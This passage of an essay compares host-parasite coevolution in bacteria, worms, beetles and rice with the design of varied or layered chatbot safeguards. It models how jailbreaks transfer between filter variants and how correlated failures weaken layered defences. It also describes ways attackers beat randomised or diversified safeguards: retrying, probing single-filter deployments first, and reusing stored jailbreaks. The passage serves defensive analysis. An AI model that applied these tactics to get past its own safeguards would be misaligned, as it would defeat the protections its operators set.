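The cells in a mixture carry different spacers but use the same proteins to act on them. Some viruses have anti-CRISPR genes for proteins that disable this machinery, whichever spacer a cell has. When van Houte and colleagues added one of these genes to their virus, the virus persisted at every level of diversity. CRISPR-immune bacteria died out about as often in the 48-clone mixtures as in the single-clone populations.

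van Houte and colleagues propose that the diversity of spacers helped to bring anti-CRISPR genes about. In a uniform population, a virus can escape through a simple mutation. In a diverse one, simple mutations soon stop helping, so natural selection strongly favours any virus that can disable the common machinery. The experiment supports part of this proposal, since the gene rescued a virus that diversity would otherwise have eliminated. But the researchers inserted the gene themselves, so they did not show that diversity causes such genes to evolve.

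The implication for software is a fairly direct inference. If a hundred shops run different filters around the same chatbot, an attack on the chatbot itself might work in all of them. Varying the filters could even encourage attackers to look for such an attack, because beating the filters one by one would no longer be worth the effort.

### Worms facing fixed and evolving bacteria

The researchers set the diversity of these bacterial mixtures at the start. The Red Queen hypothesis also predicts that an adapting parasite will favour hosts that produce varied offspring. Researchers can test this with the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has males and hermaphrodites. A hermaphrodite can fertilise its own eggs, which produces offspring with little genetic variety, or mate with a male. Biologists call mating between different individuals outcrossing.

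Morran, Schmidt and colleagues (2011), in *Running with the Red Queen: Host-parasite coevolution selects for biparental sex*, set up worm populations that could only self-fertilise, only outcross, or do either. They kept some populations away from the harmful bacterium *Serratia marcescens* and exposed others to an unchanging strain of it in every generation. For the rest, they collected bacteria from worms that had died within 24 hours and used them to infect the next generation, so the bacteria could evolve to kill the worms more effectively. The experiment ran for 30 worm generations, with five populations of each kind in each treatment.

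| Bacteria | Worms that could only self-fertilise | Outcrossing among worms that could do either |
|---|---|---|
| None | All populations survived | Stayed low |
| Fixed strain | All populations survived | Rose from 20% to over 70%, then fell back |
| Coevolving | All populations died out within 20 generations | Rose from 20% to over 70% and stayed high |

The populations that could outcross survived in every treatment. Outcrossing remained useful against the evolving strain, but was useful against the fixed strain only while the worms were still adapting. Morran and colleagues conclude that sex persists only if "the novelty does not wear off".

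The death rates are consistent with this. Among worms that could only self-fertilise, the death rate more than tripled in ten generations of coevolution. Worms that could either self-fertilise or outcross died at about the same rate after 30 generations as at the start, although their bacteria had become more dangerous. Worms that could only outcross died less often than at the start.

The experiment shows that an adapting enemy can maintain outcrossing, but not how. Outcrossing might help by producing rare genotypes, as in the Red Queen hypothesis. It might also bring several useful mutations together in one worm sooner, which would help in an escalating contest where rarity gives no advantage. For an operator, the first explanation supports running many kinds of safeguard at once, while the second supports combining the best ones quickly and updating them often.

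Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment, described in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, and acknowledge that the kind of selection in it is unclear. They started each population with about 950 worms that could only outcross and 50 that could also self-fertilise, and exposed them for 24 generations to one of four strains of the same bacterium. When the bacteria were dead or could not evolve, self-fertilisation spread with all four strains. When the bacteria could evolve, it still spread against the mild and moderately deadly strains but remained rare against the two deadliest. Morran and colleagues had used one of these two, which kills about 90 per cent of worms. The simulations had likewise suggested that parasites must do severe harm for the benefits of sex to outweigh its disadvantages.

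New parasites may not favour outcrossing for long if they are not adapting to the hosts. *Turnover in local parasite populations temporarily favors host outcrossing over self‐fertilization* describes an experiment with several strains of the same bacterium, in which changing the local parasites favoured outcrossing only temporarily.

Other worm experiments have gone against the prediction. Masri, Schulte and colleagues (2013), in *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing*, let the worms coevolve with a different bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*. In two independent experiments, the share of outcrossing males fell and then remained stable. Outcrossing depends on males, and the parasite harmed them more than it harmed hermaphrodites. If varied offspring still had an advantage, it did not make up for the losses among the males.

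*Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites* came closer to testing varied offspring directly. Researchers bred sexual and asexual offspring from hosts caught in the same wild population, then exposed them to parasites collected either at the same time as the parents or a year later. Over that year, the parasites became better at multiplying inside the asexual offspring but not inside the sexual ones. The sexual offspring were twice as resistant to the later parasites.

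### Reshuffling genes in beetles

Species that always reproduce sexually can still differ in how thoroughly they reshuffle their genes. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, matching chromosomes swap segments in a process called recombination, and more frequent swaps produce more new gene combinations. If parasites give hosts with rare combinations an advantage, they should also favour more recombination.

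Kerstes, Bérénos and colleagues (2012), in *Antagonistic experimental coevolution with a parasite increases host recombination frequency*, tested this with red flour beetles and a single-celled parasite that must kill its host to spread. They split each of eight beetle lines in two, keeping one half with parasites that evolved alongside it and the other without parasites. After 11 generations, they measured recombination in males from four of the lines, using genetic markers at each end of ten stretches of chromosome.

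Recombination was more frequent in the coevolved beetles over short stretches, but not over long ones. Kerstes and colleagues argue that recombination could still have increased everywhere. The observed recombination between two markers cannot exceed 50 per cent, and long stretches are already close to that limit, so even a large increase would be hard to see. This is plausible, but they could make only 13 direct comparisons between paired lines.

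The experiment did not include beetles exposed to non-evolving parasites, so it cannot separate the effect of coevolution from that of infection. The researchers point to their earlier work, in which recombination increased in beetles exposed to coevolving parasites but did not change after 12 generations with non-evolving ones. A follow-up experiment did not confirm the increase, perhaps because the beetles had too little genetic variation to respond.

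Other results from the same beetles are mixed. The coevolved lines kept more genetic diversity than the parasite-free lines, as the Red Queen hypothesis predicts. But they also became more resistant overall while the parasites became less infective, which looks more like the hosts winning an arms race. Kerstes and colleagues suggest that selection for rare types and selection for greater resistance both acted early on, and that the fluctuations later died away.

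According to the review *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes*, coevolution between *C. elegans* and a pathogen apparently increased recombination in the pathogen but not in the worm. Each pathogen population also became less varied, while separate populations diverged from one another. This resembles a chase-type contest, in which being rare is no advantage.

### How much disease diversity prevents

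These experiments mostly test whether parasites favour variety, not whether variety reduces disease overall. *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) measured the monoculture effect by combining 102 studies, with 2,004 measurements from 81 host-parasite pairings. It separated experiments, in which researchers controlled both host diversity and exposure to parasites, from surveys of wild populations.

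| Kind of study | Number of studies | Parasitism in more diverse populations |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on hosts other than crops | 25 | About 20% lower |
| Experiments on crops | 55 | About 50% lower |
| Surveys of wild populations | 22 | No consistent relation |

For hosts other than crops, the 95 per cent interval for the average reduction runs from about 1 per cent to about 32 per cent, so the benefit could be small. The 50 per cent figure for crops is an average over 235 experiments. If each of the 55 studies counts once, the reduction is about 42 per cent. Gibson and Nguyen found no sign that selective publication of small studies had inflated their results.

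Crops probably benefited more because researchers already knew how well each variety resisted the disease in 54 of the 55 crop studies. In 22 of the 25 studies of other hosts, they combined genotypes without knowing how resistant each one was. Two genotypes can differ in many genes and still be vulnerable to the same parasites. By analogy, guard models from two different companies might miss the same jailbreaks, in which case an operator would gain little by using both.

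The crop result also includes some benefit from resistance itself. Mixtures with unequal shares of each variety reduced disease more than equal mixtures did, and more than half of the unequal mixtures had extra plants of the resistant varieties. Those extra plants should reduce disease even if mixing adds nothing.

Gibson and Nguyen cite earlier reviews in which mixtures of crop varieties yielded on average about 2 to 4 per cent more than single varieties, with a larger advantage where parasites were common. In Lively's invented garden, by contrast, the varied crop had the lower average yield.

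The effect varied greatly between studies. For hosts other than crops, Gibson and Nguyen attribute 82 per cent of the observed variation to real differences rather than sampling error. They tested 11 factors that might explain these differences, including the type of host, how harmful the parasite was and how many host species it could infect, but none had a consistent effect.

### Why wild populations can show either pattern

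In an experiment, the researcher sets the hosts' diversity, so parasites can't affect it. In the wild, parasites and host diversity can affect each other. The biologist S. Meagher pointed out in 1999 that these two effects push the correlation between them in opposite directions.

If something other than disease determines how diverse each population is, parasites spread more easily in the less diverse populations, and low diversity goes with heavy infection. Meagher found this pattern for a parasitic worm in deer mice on some Michigan islands, where the genetic make-up of the mice seemed to depend on the few animals that had first arrived.

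If the hosts instead evolve in response to their parasites, abundant parasites repeatedly cut back the common genotypes and let rare ones increase, while a few genotypes can take over where parasites are scarce. The most heavily infected populations then end up the most diverse, even though diversity protects them from still heavier infection.

Gibson and Nguyen found both patterns. Across all 22 surveys the average correlation was –0.03, with an interval from –0.21 to 0.15. It was –0.46 in island populations and –0.54 in threatened species, but only three species in their data were threatened. Threatened species may be losing diversity for reasons unrelated to disease. Two of the strongest positive correlations came from freshwater snails infected by trematodes, a group of parasitic flatworms.

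One of those positive results came from King, Jokela and Lively's survey of a New Zealand snail, the same species Gibson, Delph and Lively used to measure the cost of sex. In three surveys of this species summarised by Slowinski and colleagues, snails reproduced sexually more often where trematodes were more common. This held across lakes and streams, and across sites within the same lake. The surveys alone cannot rule out that some other feature of these places encourages both sex and parasites.

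Comparing sites within the same lake makes some alternative explanations less likely. Gibson and Nguyen also support their explanation by citing experimental evidence that trematodes select against common snail genotypes. *The maintenance of sex, clonal dynamics, and host-parasite coevolution (2009)* describes how this selection might let sexual and asexual snails coexist for a time.

A survey of AI companies could mislead in the same way. If companies respond to frequent attacks by adding more kinds of safeguard, then more varied safeguards will be associated with more jailbreaks, even if the variety prevents some of them.

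### Rice mixtures

In the best-known field trial of a crop mixture, published in 2000, Zhu and colleagues grew different rice varieties together to control rice blast, a fungal disease. Gibson and Nguyen report that mixing halved the damage from blast, doubled the yield of a desirable variety and made fungicides unnecessary. *Rice Varieties Intercropping Induced Soil Metabolic and Microbial Recruiting* gives a larger average reduction for rice mixtures, 94 per cent, but that figure covers only the susceptible varieties, not the whole field.

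The trial may have worked so well partly because the varieties were very different. It combined a variety of japonica, one of the two main subspecies of rice, with two hybrids of the other, indica. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* suggests that local fungal strains had specialised on one subspecies or the other. If so, a strain from one subspecies would have done poorly when it landed on neighbouring plants of the other.

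Farmers in Niigata Prefecture, Japan, have used a mixture of much more similar plants. They grow Koshihikari rice, which has a reputation for good taste but resists blast poorly. Breeders produced several lines that closely resemble it but carry different resistance genes, so farmers can sell the mixed harvest as one product. In 2005 the prefecture switched all 94,000 hectares of its Koshihikari to a mixture of four lines. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) reports the results until 2019.

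Two lines that the common local strains could infect always made up 30 per cent of the seed, and lines that those strains could not infect made up the other 70 per cent. Officials monitored the fungus every year and changed the resistant lines every two or three years. The average occurrence of blast on leaves fell from 46.1 per cent in 1995–2004 to 9.5 per cent in 2005–2019. On panicles, the branches that bear the grain, it fell from 52.9 to 9.6 per cent. Farmers also used less fungicide.

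These falls of about 80 per cent include effects other than the benefit of mixing. Niigata converted all its Koshihikari at once, so the comparison is between two periods, with no unmixed fields from the same years to compare against. The new seed also made 70 per cent of the plants resistant. If disease had fallen in proportion to the number of susceptible plants, it would have dropped by about 70 per cent with no further benefit from variety. Clean seed and close monitoring also helped.

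### Mixing varieties and stacking genes

Breeders can also put the same set of resistance genes into every plant, which biologists call stacking or pyramiding. This resembles layering defences, since the fungus has to overcome all the genes to infect any plant. A mixture of plants with one gene each is more like varying defences between deployments.

Two figures from Ishikawa and colleagues' simulation show why stacking is attractive. The simulation allows up to 100 million blast lesions in a season and a mutation rate of one in 100,000. If the fungus needs one mutation to overcome each gene, about 1,000 lesions would carry a mutation against any single gene. If mutations against two genes arise independently and must appear together, the expected number of lesions carrying both is 0.01 per season, or about one every hundred seasons.

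The calculation fails if the fungus can overcome the genes one at a time. If a nearby field contains plants with only the first gene, a strain that overcomes it can multiply there, and then needs only one more mutation to infect the stacked plants. A mixture of single-gene plants could therefore help the fungus overcome a stack of the same genes. The same reasoning, again an inference, applies to an operator who protects some deployments with a single filter and others with that filter plus a guard model. Attackers can work out how to beat the filter alone before they try the combination.

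There is some evidence from the bacteria that stacking works. The virus never produced an escape mutant against five of the clones, and three of those five carried more than one spacer against it. They were protected even when grown alone, whereas most single-clone populations soon faced a virus that could infect them. But stacked defences are much less useful if one change can defeat them all, as the anti-CRISPR gene might by disabling the machinery that every spacer depends on.

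A resistance gene in rice often fails within a few years when farmers plant it on its own. The Niigata mixture avoided this, but it changed which strains of the fungus were common. One strain that could infect the old Koshihikari but none of the new lines fell from about 42 to 22 per cent of samples in the first year. Two strains that could infect both susceptible lines became dominant and stayed so until 2019. The mixture therefore favoured strains that could infect more of the plants in it.

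No strain emerged that could infect every line. Strains that overcame the resistant lines were rare in farmers' fields, and none could infect all the lines in a 15-year simulation under conditions that favoured the disease. Ishikawa and colleagues credit the regular changes of resistant lines and the smaller fungal population, which would produce fewer mutants. They also suggest that the susceptible plants helped, because strains without any new abilities could still thrive on them and kept the newer strains from spreading. An operator could hardly copy this last tactic, because it would mean leaving some deployments easy to jailbreak.

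Two other prefectures used mixtures on smaller areas:

- In Miyagi, growers changed their mixture in 1997 to stop one strain from increasing. From 2008 to 2014 they grew an equal mixture of seven resistant lines without an outbreak.
- In Toyama, farmers have grown a mixture of three resistant lines on about 300 hectares since 2003, with half the usual chemicals.

The Toyama mixture has kept working without the rotation that Niigata relied on. Ishikawa and colleagues' model suggests that mixtures on such small areas could last for more than 50 years, because the fungal population stays too small to produce many successful mutants. A safeguard that only a few deployments use might similarly last longer if attackers make fewer attempts against it.

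### Which parasites does diversity work against?

How specialised the parasites are may explain some of the variation that Gibson and Nguyen could not. Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, combined their data on animals and bacteria with those of an earlier review, for a total of 211 comparisons from 48 studies. On average, parasites did 0.29 standard deviations worse in more diverse host populations. This effect was clear only for parasites that infect a single host species. The estimates for parasites that infect several host species were also negative, but could have arisen by chance.

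We would expect this from the infection matrices if parasites that infect only one host species also infect a narrower range of genotypes within it. Paplauskas assumes they do because few studies have measured this directly, and notes that the assumption limits his conclusions. Gibson and Nguyen had also tested whether the number of host species a parasite infects matters, and found no consistent effect in their experiments.

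Paplauskas also asked whether diversity makes the size of an epidemic more predictable. Suppose there are ten host genotypes and a single parasite strain that can infect only one of them. If each genotype has its own population, one population is entirely vulnerable and nine are safe. If the same hosts are mixed evenly across the ten populations, a tenth of each is vulnerable. The average number of vulnerable hosts is the same, but the worst outcome is much milder. Mixing lowers average infection only if the parasite spreads less easily when the hosts it can infect are further apart.

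If all ten strains are present, at least one of them can spread quickly through any uniform host population. Mixing hosts slows all ten strains, so the average benefit should be larger. Gibson and Nguyen describe an experiment by Ganz and Ebert in which host diversity limited infection only when the parasites were diverse too.

Paplauskas found no overall effect of diversity on how much epidemics varied. Among single-host parasites, host diversity tended to make outcomes more consistent when the parasites were uniform and less consistent when they were varied. Neither tendency was statistically clear by itself, but the difference between them was. Almost all the comparisons with uniform parasites came from laboratories, and three quarters of those with varied parasites came from the field, so the pattern may reflect the setting as much as the parasites' diversity.

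Naturally more diverse populations showed no benefit, with an estimate of 0.03 standard deviations in the opposite direction. Less inbred hosts had a clear benefit of 0.51 standard deviations. The result for natural populations agrees with Gibson and Nguyen's surveys, which showed no consistent pattern, though both analyses draw on many of the same studies.

### When temperature changes the match

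Ramirez and Gibson tested the objection that a changing environment can disrupt the pairings of host and parasite. They used a nematode that attacks peanut roots and a bacterium that infects the nematode. The bacterium's spores must stick to the worm's skin before they can infect it, and how well they stick depends on the pairing of worm and bacterium. The researchers combined six worm lines with bacteria from five places at 25, 30 and 35°C, and examined 7,620 worms for spores.

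The share of worms with spores clearly depended on the pairing at the lowest and highest temperatures, but the evidence for this was weaker at 30°C. The ranking of some pairings also changed with temperature. For example, bacteria from one site attached to relatively few worms of two lines at 25°C but to relatively many at 35°C. Such changes in ranking are the more serious problem for the Red Queen hypothesis, because a genotype that parasites favour in a cool season might be the safer one in a hot season.

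The order of the pairings was partly the same at both temperatures, scoring between 0.41 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ramirez and Gibson think temperature may not greatly disrupt the advantage of rare hosts in this species. Their experiment measured only the first step of infection, and the bacteria from each site may have included several genotypes. Studies of water fleas and a closely related bacterium found no sign that the environment changes which parasites can infect which hosts.

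## When variety helps a defender, in theory

Simple probability shows what determines how many safeguards the publisher should run in its hundred bookshops, a number that trials with rice and worms can't provide. Suppose the publisher develops $K$ different safeguards, or variants, and installs each one in an equal share of the shops. A reader then finds a jailbreak that opens one variant, meaning that the jailbreak gets the culprit's name out of every shop running that variant. The transfer probability, $t$, is the chance that the same jailbreak opens any other given variant.

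### How much one jailbreak opens

The jailbreak opens the $1/K$ of the shops that run the first variant, and it opens each other variant with probability $t$. On average it opens a share

$$\frac{1}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)t$$

of all the shops.

| Number of variants | $t = 0$ | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
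| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.901 |

Ten variants reduce the damage by 90 per cent if jailbreaks never transfer, but by only 9 per cent if they transfer nine times in ten. In the second case, adding another ninety variants barely helps, because the share can't fall below $t$. An operator who already has ten variants will therefore usually gain more by making them less alike than by adding to them. At $t = 0.5$, going from ten variants to twenty lowers the share from 0.55 to 0.525, while reducing $t$ to 0.4 lowers it to 0.46.

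*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning systems, gives a similar warning. Some of these defences make random choices each time they run, and the number of possible combinations can be enormous. But an attacker often needs to consider only a moderate number of them to construct an input that works against the rest.

The average transfer probability also leaves out how the weaknesses are grouped. Suppose the ten variants form two families of five, and a jailbreak for one variant opens its whole family and nothing else. The average $t$ is then 4/9, one jailbreak opens half the shops, and a second, for the other family, opens the rest. If the same amount of transfer were scattered at random among the variants, the first jailbreak would still open half the shops on average, but a second would leave about two of the ten variants closed.

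Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues capture this difference by counting the attacks needed and dividing by the number of models in the pool. Breaking nine of ten variants takes nine attacks when no attack transfers, for a score of 0.9, but only two with the two families, for a score of 0.2. The researchers point out that the usual measures assume an attacker who either has a single input or attacks every model separately, while real attackers fall somewhere in between.

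### Mixing variants as a game

The column for $t = 0$ also gives the solution to a simple game. The publisher chooses a variant for a shop, and an attacker who cannot see the choice picks a jailbreak that works on only one variant. The attacker wins if the two match. If 70 per cent of the shops run the same variant, the attacker targets it and wins 70 per cent of the time. The publisher does best by choosing all $K$ variants equally often, which gives the attacker a $1/K$ chance of winning whichever variant they target.

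This comes close to the Red Queen argument, because the attacker targets whatever is common. But no variant is rare in the equal mixture, and the benefit is a lower success rate for the attacker across all the shops. The publisher also chooses the mixture, whereas parasites and hosts may cycle around such a balance indefinitely.

Researchers have studied this game in detail for image classifiers, programs that label pictures. The attacker changes a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) added a small penalty for the attacker, representing a limited number of queries or the risk of detection. They proved that no fixed classifier is then the best defence against every attack, and that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case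 guarantee. They also found that an attack that works on every classifier is never the best attack on any of them, which resembles the way some parasites lose fitness by infecting many hosts. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that when both sides may randomise, the game always has an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than a little by changing its strategy.

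These results show that a good mixture exists, but not how to build one. Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of two classifiers that labelled 55 per cent of pictures correctly under attack, compared with 42 per cent for a standard defence. Two other groups later broke it, and one of them explains why it failed in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023).

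Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of pictures on which an attacker can fool each of two classifiers. Let $w$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either one, but cannot fool both with the same change. Choosing between the classifiers at random beats using the better one alone only if

$$w > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|.$$

When this holds, the best mixture is half and half, and the attacker succeeds on a share $\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - w)$ of the pictures. For example, if the attacker can fool each classifier on 40 per cent of pictures and $w$ is 30 per cent, mixing reduces the attacker's success to 25 per cent. If the second classifier is much weaker, with $\eta_1 = 0.3$ and $\eta_2 = 0.8$, $w$ would have to exceed 0.5 for mixing to help, but it cannot exceed 0.3. The publisher should then use the stronger classifier everywhere. The mixture that failed had a second member that the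 attacker could always fool.

For a larger set of classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag rank them from strongest to weakest and show that no mixture can push the attacker's success rate below the smallest $\eta_k/k$, where $\eta_k$ is the success rate against the $k$th classifier alone. If the attacker can always fool each of $K$ classifiers on its own, this floor is $1/K$, as in the simple game. The paper also proves that a random mixture is never worse than its worst member.

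Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five small classifiers to complement one another, but the attacker's success rate fell only from 58 per cent against the first one alone to 53 per cent against the mixture. The floor would be 12 per cent if all five were as strong as the first and no two shared a weakness. In the formula for shops, the result corresponds to a transfer probability of about 0.9, assuming that all five classifiers are equally easy to fool, and on the same pictures.

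The theorem does not depend on how the classifiers work, and it covers any limited set of changes, so it should also hold for two text filters. But the measured gain may not carry over, because these attackers could make only tiny changes to a picture. Someone writing a jailbreak can reword the whole request, so a single wording is more likely to get past both filters. The theorem also assumes that the attacker gets only one attempt at each random draw.

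### One open variant may be enough

So far the publisher has counted the share of shops that a jailbreak opens. A reader who just wants to know who did it needs only one. Suppose each variant has a 5 per cent chance of being open to this reader, independently of the others. With a single variant everywhere, the reader succeeds with probability 0.05. With ten variants, the chance that at least one is open is

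$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40.$$

Variety has made the reader eight times as likely to succeed. To bring that chance back down to 0.05, the publisher would need ten safeguards that each have about a 0.005 chance of being open, a tenth of the original's.

The expected share of open shops is 5 per cent in both arrangements. A uniform service is usually closed everywhere and occasionally open everywhere, while a varied one is quite often open in a few places and almost never open in all of them. Which is preferable depends on how the harm grows:

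- If each open shop does the same additional harm, the two arrangements are equally bad on average.
- If one leaked answer does all the harm, as with the name of the culprit or dangerous instructions that anyone can copy, uniformity is better.
- If serious harm requires most of the shops to fail together, variety is far better.

Parasites have no equivalent of the second possibility, because infecting one host leaves the others healthy until the parasite reaches them. But once one holder leaks a secret, it stays exposed even if the other holders protect it.

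If the ten variants shared every weakness, they would all be open or closed together, and the chance that at least one is open would fall back to 0.05. Making the variants less alike limits how far each jailbreak spreads, but also gives a determined attacker more chances to find an opening.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) describes the same reversal in older computer systems. Its example is the Internet's thirteen root name servers, which help computers find the addresses of websites. The service keeps running as long as one server does, so an attacker who wants to shut it down must disable all thirteen. But an attacker might be able to corrupt the whole set by tampering with one server, and each additional server gives that attacker another way in. Likewise, the publisher's hundred shops make the chatbot hard to take offline but protect a secret poorly.

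### Two layers and what they share

The publisher could also layer several variants in every shop. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a comparable suggestion about hiring algorithms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They argue that if a varied population of algorithms makes better use of information, a single algorithm that combines them all can do at least as well, though they are unsure whether this is practical. Layering safeguards removes the problem of the weakest variant, because an attacker can no longer choose which one to face.

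Suppose that attacks get past the first layer with probability $p_1$ and past the second with probability $p_2$. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that an attack passes both as

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

Here $\sigma_1 = \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ measures how much the first layer's results vary from one attack to the next, $\sigma_2$ is the same quantity for the second layer, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' failures, which is zero when they fail independently. If each layer lets through a tenth of attacks, both fail with probability 0.01 at $\rho = 0$, 0.055 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.10 at $\rho = 1$. At $\rho = 0.5$, the second layer therefore stops 45% of the attacks that pass the first, compared with the 90% expected from multiplying the two failure rates.

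The correlation is harder to interpret when the layers differ in strength. With $p_1 = 0.1$ and $p_2 = 0.3$, it cannot exceed about 0.51, the value at which every attack that passes the stronger layer also passes the weaker one. A correlation of 0.5 would then mean that the weaker layer adds almost no protection. At the other extreme, two layers that each miss a tenth of attacks would together stop every attack if they never missed the same one, which requires a correlation of only −0.11.

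Why should layers fail together at all, if different teams built them by different methods? Littlewood and Strigini's answer is that some attacks are harder to detect than others. They consider two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of an attack. Detector A misses a particular attack $x$ with probability $\theta_A(x)$, and detector B misses it with probability $\theta_B(x)$. Even if the two detectors fail independently on each particular attack, the chance that both miss the next one is

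$$Q_A Q_B + \mathrm{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

where $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are their average miss rates. The covariance is positive when the attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Two detectors each miss 2 per cent of ordinary attacks and 82 per cent of hard ones. One attack in ten is hard, so each misses 10 per cent overall. If the same attacks are hard for both detectors, both miss an attack 6.8 per cent of the time. If a different tenth of attacks is hard for each, that falls to 0.36 per cent, below the 1 per cent expected if their misses were independent. Testing each detector on its own against a general mix of attacks could not distinguish the two cases, because the average miss rates are the same.

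An adaptive attacker increases the difference further. If the detectors share the same weaknesses, the attacker can send only the attacks that exploit them and pass both detectors 67 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for the best type of attack when the detectors' weaknesses differ.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish ways of pursuing variety by how much designers can expect from them. Designers who only keep two development teams apart can hope, at best, that the teams' systems fail independently. They may do better by making the teams use different methods, and better still by choosing methods whose known weaknesses don't overlap. The two detectors that perform best individually are therefore not necessarily the best pair, and an operator needs each detector's miss rate for each type of attack to choose a pair. Littlewood and Strigini also report that independently written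 programs often failed together in experiments, although several versions combined were still much more reliable on average than one.

Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probability against the objection that attackers act deliberately. They argue that the system's owner is uncertain what comes next, even if the attacker knows exactly. This seems right for a crowd of users trying many things, and for the time until the first successful jailbreak. It fits less well afterwards because, as they note, intruders who have found a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, so the next attack is no longer a random draw from the earlier mix of attacks.

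The two-layer formula assumes that both layers judge the same input. In a real service, one layer may rewrite the question before the next reads it, and the attacker may tailor a jailbreak to the whole sequence. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore treat the jailbreak success rate against the whole service as a separate quantity, which an operator has to measure directly.

### Trying again

An operator might run several variants and draw one afresh for every question, so that attackers never know which safeguard they face. Suppose one variant in five is open to a particular jailbreak. A single try succeeds with probability 0.2, as it would against a randomly chosen shop with a fixed variant. But against the fixed variant, repeating the same question changes nothing, while against the fresh draws ten tries succeed with probability

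$$1 - 0.8^{10} = 0.89.$$

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the advantage of retrying against a randomised defence the Nag Factor, a term borrowed from research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a randomised defence stops an input with probability $p$ on each try, it stops all of $N$ tries with probability $p^N$, which shrinks as $N$ grows. A fixed defence stops a given input either every time or never. Lucas and colleagues assume that queries are cheap and carry little risk, and that success is worth a lot to the attacker. These assumptions fit many public chatbots fairly well.

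Tying the choice of variant to the shop or the account would be safer, because a repeated question would always meet the same safeguard. But a reader could still visit ten different shops, and if twenty of the hundred shops are open, the chance of finding at least one open shop is about 0.90.

Redrawing the variant at every try has some value against a better-equipped attacker. Suppose the attacker has a separate jailbreak for each of five variants, and none of them transfers. Against a fixed but unknown variant, the attacker needs three tries on average and never more than five. If the variant is redrawn at every try, the average rises to five and there is no upper limit. Redrawing therefore at most about doubles this attacker's work, but it also lets an attacker with only one jailbreak keep retrying until the matching variant comes up, which would not work against a fixed variant.

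A small number of variants may provide most of the benefit of unpredictability. Lucas and colleagues examined a defence for image classifiers that adds random noise to a picture and then cleans it up. Under one standard set of attacks, the defended classifier labelled 67 per cent of pictures correctly with a single fixed noise pattern and 83 per cent when it alternated between two. Three patterns did as well as fresh noise every time, which gave 88 per cent.

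Asking a language model the same question again is also a repeated draw, since the answer can differ each time. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacking and a defending model against each other, criticises an earlier safety guarantee for covering only the average over a model's possible answers. Under that guarantee, some answers could still be unsafe as long as safe ones outweighed them, and a user who asks ten times has ten chances of getting an unsafe one.

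Repeated attempts help attackers only if they can recognise success. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) proposes that the defender sometimes pretend to accept a harmful request and return a harmless, uninformative answer that looks like an ordinary mistake. The attacker then misjudges which attempts work. In the model, this removes the advantage of having many combinations to try. The tactic would be less attractive for a service with many false refusals, because customers with innocent questions would receive made-up answers and might believe them.

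### Failed attempts and stored attacks

In the bacterial mixtures, a virus that entered the wrong cell was destroyed, whereas an attacker whose prompt fails loses only a query. This is the most important difference between jailbreaks and parasites, because variety stops a parasite from spreading mainly by wasting the offspring that land in hosts they can't infect. An attacker who can keep trying at no risk will eventually find a variant that the attack works on, and having ten variants only makes the search ten times as long.

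An operator can make failure more expensive, for example by closing accounts that send suspicious requests. Suppose each try meets an open variant with probability $s$, and each failed try gets the attacker shut out with probability $d$. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being shut out is

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)d}.$$

With ten variants and no transfer, $s$ is 0.1. The attacker is certain to succeed eventually if failures never lead to a ban ($d = 0$), but the chance falls to 0.53 if one failure in ten leads to a ban, and to 0.18 if half of them do. Against a uniform service, the same working jailbreak would succeed at the first try, so the threat of a ban would make no difference. Variety and bans therefore reinforce each other, though the effect weakens if an attacker can easily open new accounts.

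Attackers can also store old jailbreaks easily, so a safeguard does not regain its protection by becoming rare, as a host can. If attackers have broken $m$ of $K$ variants and nothing transfers, they can jailbreak $m/K$ of the shops, and this share can only rise unless the publisher introduces something new. If attackers break one variant a month, ten variants delay complete failure until the tenth month, which gives the publisher time to repair or replace the broken ones.

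Alotaibi and Ahmed built this assumption into their tests by starting each attack on a safeguard from prompts that already worked on the unprotected model, as an attacker with a collection of such prompts would. There is also a precedent in malware detection, where some detectors regularly change their configuration to make attacks harder. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested several of these detectors on Android and Windows programs and still evaded them at high rates, partly with attacks that transferred from one detector to another.

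### What variety costs

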